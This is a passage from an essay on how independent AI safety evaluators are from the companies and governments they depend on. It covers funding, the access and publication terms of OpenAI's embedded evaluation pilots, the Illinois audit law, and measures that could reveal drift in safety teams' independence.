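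He documents connections but no altered findings, and says he is concerned partly about whether the public will trust the evaluators. The bias could also run in either direction, because a donor with AI investments may prefer reassuring results and a charity that exists to reduce AI risk may expect alarming ones.

A shared outlook may matter more than any donor's instructions. Asterisk's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica* quotes a historian as saying that RAND didn't test recruits for ideological correctness because it didn't need to. Evaluators who share an outlook may likewise agree about which risks deserve attention before anyone offers them a grant.

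Donations can also stop. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls charitable support unpredictable and proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund. No single company could then cut off an evaluator it disliked, though the industry could still let the fund shrink.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new body to accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on outside assessors the companies choose. "Entirely" is too strong, because government testers also do this work, but a company usually does decide who gets access.

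### Access and the right to publish

A company that doesn't pay an evaluator influences it mainly through the access it grants. Two months after Sam Altman promised "employee-like access", OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees at all. None could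 read the company's internal Slack messages.

Von Arx said employees help evaluators find their blind spots, much as contact with staff officers had helped the wartime analysts.

OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce wrote that its access during its own six-week pilot "is not comparable to" an employee's. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

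Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may make models safer, but it isn't much of a check on OpenAI.

The evaluators have stronger publication rights than most defense analysts had. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. For an earlier report on the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR let each company decide which of its non-public evidence could appear,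 but gave none of them editorial control.

Transluce controls the text of its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version goes to the board's Safety and Security Committee. This restriction is serious because, as Apollo argues, some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, often long before release. The public could read a reassuring report on released models while only the committee saw a worrying result about a newer one.

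These terms are still better than Harold Larnder's wartime rules, because evaluators can at least tell readers what they were unable to see. But the pilots last only weeks or months, and OpenAI can decide not to repeat them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if they have little influence on decisions. METR had earlier clarified that it did not mean to claim that it was auditing companies or providing meaningful oversight.

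Government evaluators depend on companies for access too. UK AISI wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it needs enough time to test a model, check the results and report to the developer before release. It was still working out how much information companies should share.

Government evaluators also have a sponsor. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials asked staff at CAISSI, the US government's center for AI safety, to report informally to a White House office. The center is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. Even if government evaluators are well protected from companies, they may still find it hard to contradict a president.

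### The Illinois audits

Illinois will be the first American state to require outside audits. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. California and New York require companies only to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

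The auditor must have technical expertise and can't have any financial interest in the company apart from the fee. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, adds that the fee can't depend on the results. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the company must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it published with redactions. The auditors will therefore be legally entitled to evidence that METR and Apollo have to negotiate for.

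But the auditors will check only whether the company has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate for that purpose. A company could follow its own safety framework and pass the audit even if the framework overlooked an important danger. The company also hires the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year. A fee that doesn't depend on the audit's result only partly solves that problem.

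State officials may not see everything the auditor found. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, points out that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted report. The company must keep each full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. An investigator with the power to demand documents might therefore get the full report after an accident, but regulators trying to prevent the accident may have only the published version.

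### Measures that would reveal drift

Many safety teams began with little independence, so evidence of drift has to come from comparing the same team over several years. A useful measure is the share of its work that a team chooses for itself. The University of Rochester protected such a share at the Center for Naval Analyses, and an AI company could report the share of its safety team's staff time and computing power that goes to work the team chose. It should report both, because a team with time but no computing power can't investigate much. Someone outside the team's management should also review the subjects of this work, since a company could meet a quota with harmless ones.

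A company's board could also track what happens to staff who report adverse findings, comparing their promotions, pay and departures over the next two years with those of colleagues who did similar work but reported nothing unwelcome. The numbers will usually be small, so Blackett's warning about chance applies. Suppose four members of a ten-person team write adverse reports, and two of those four then leave while everyone else stays. If departures were unrelated to the reports, two departures would both come from those four about 13 percent of the time. Several companies would have to pool their figures, or keep them for years, before a pattern meant much.

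A company could also record how often an adverse finding changed a release, how long the decision took, and who overruled the staff when nothing changed. It could count how often a team narrowed or shortened a test after managers had set a release date, which would help to detect the pressure that *Frontier AI Auditing* describes.

Some of the records will soon exist for outside evaluators. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined, and Apollo can report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. If later pilots have more refusals and redactions for similar work, evaluators are losing access. The Safety and Security Committee will be able to compare Transluce's full findings with the public version and see whether the missing passages contained mostly trade secrets or unfavorable findings.

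Counts of public disputes are less reliable. The Failure First project has collected 55 events that bear on independence at 17 AI safety organizations, but such a collection will miss quiet pressure and may make a company look better because journalists pay it less attention. The anonymous reports that Illinois requires companies to accept will also be ambiguous, since fewer reports could mean fewer problems or more frightened employees. A yearly anonymous survey could help show which, if it asked staff whether they had left anything out of a report because of how managers might react.
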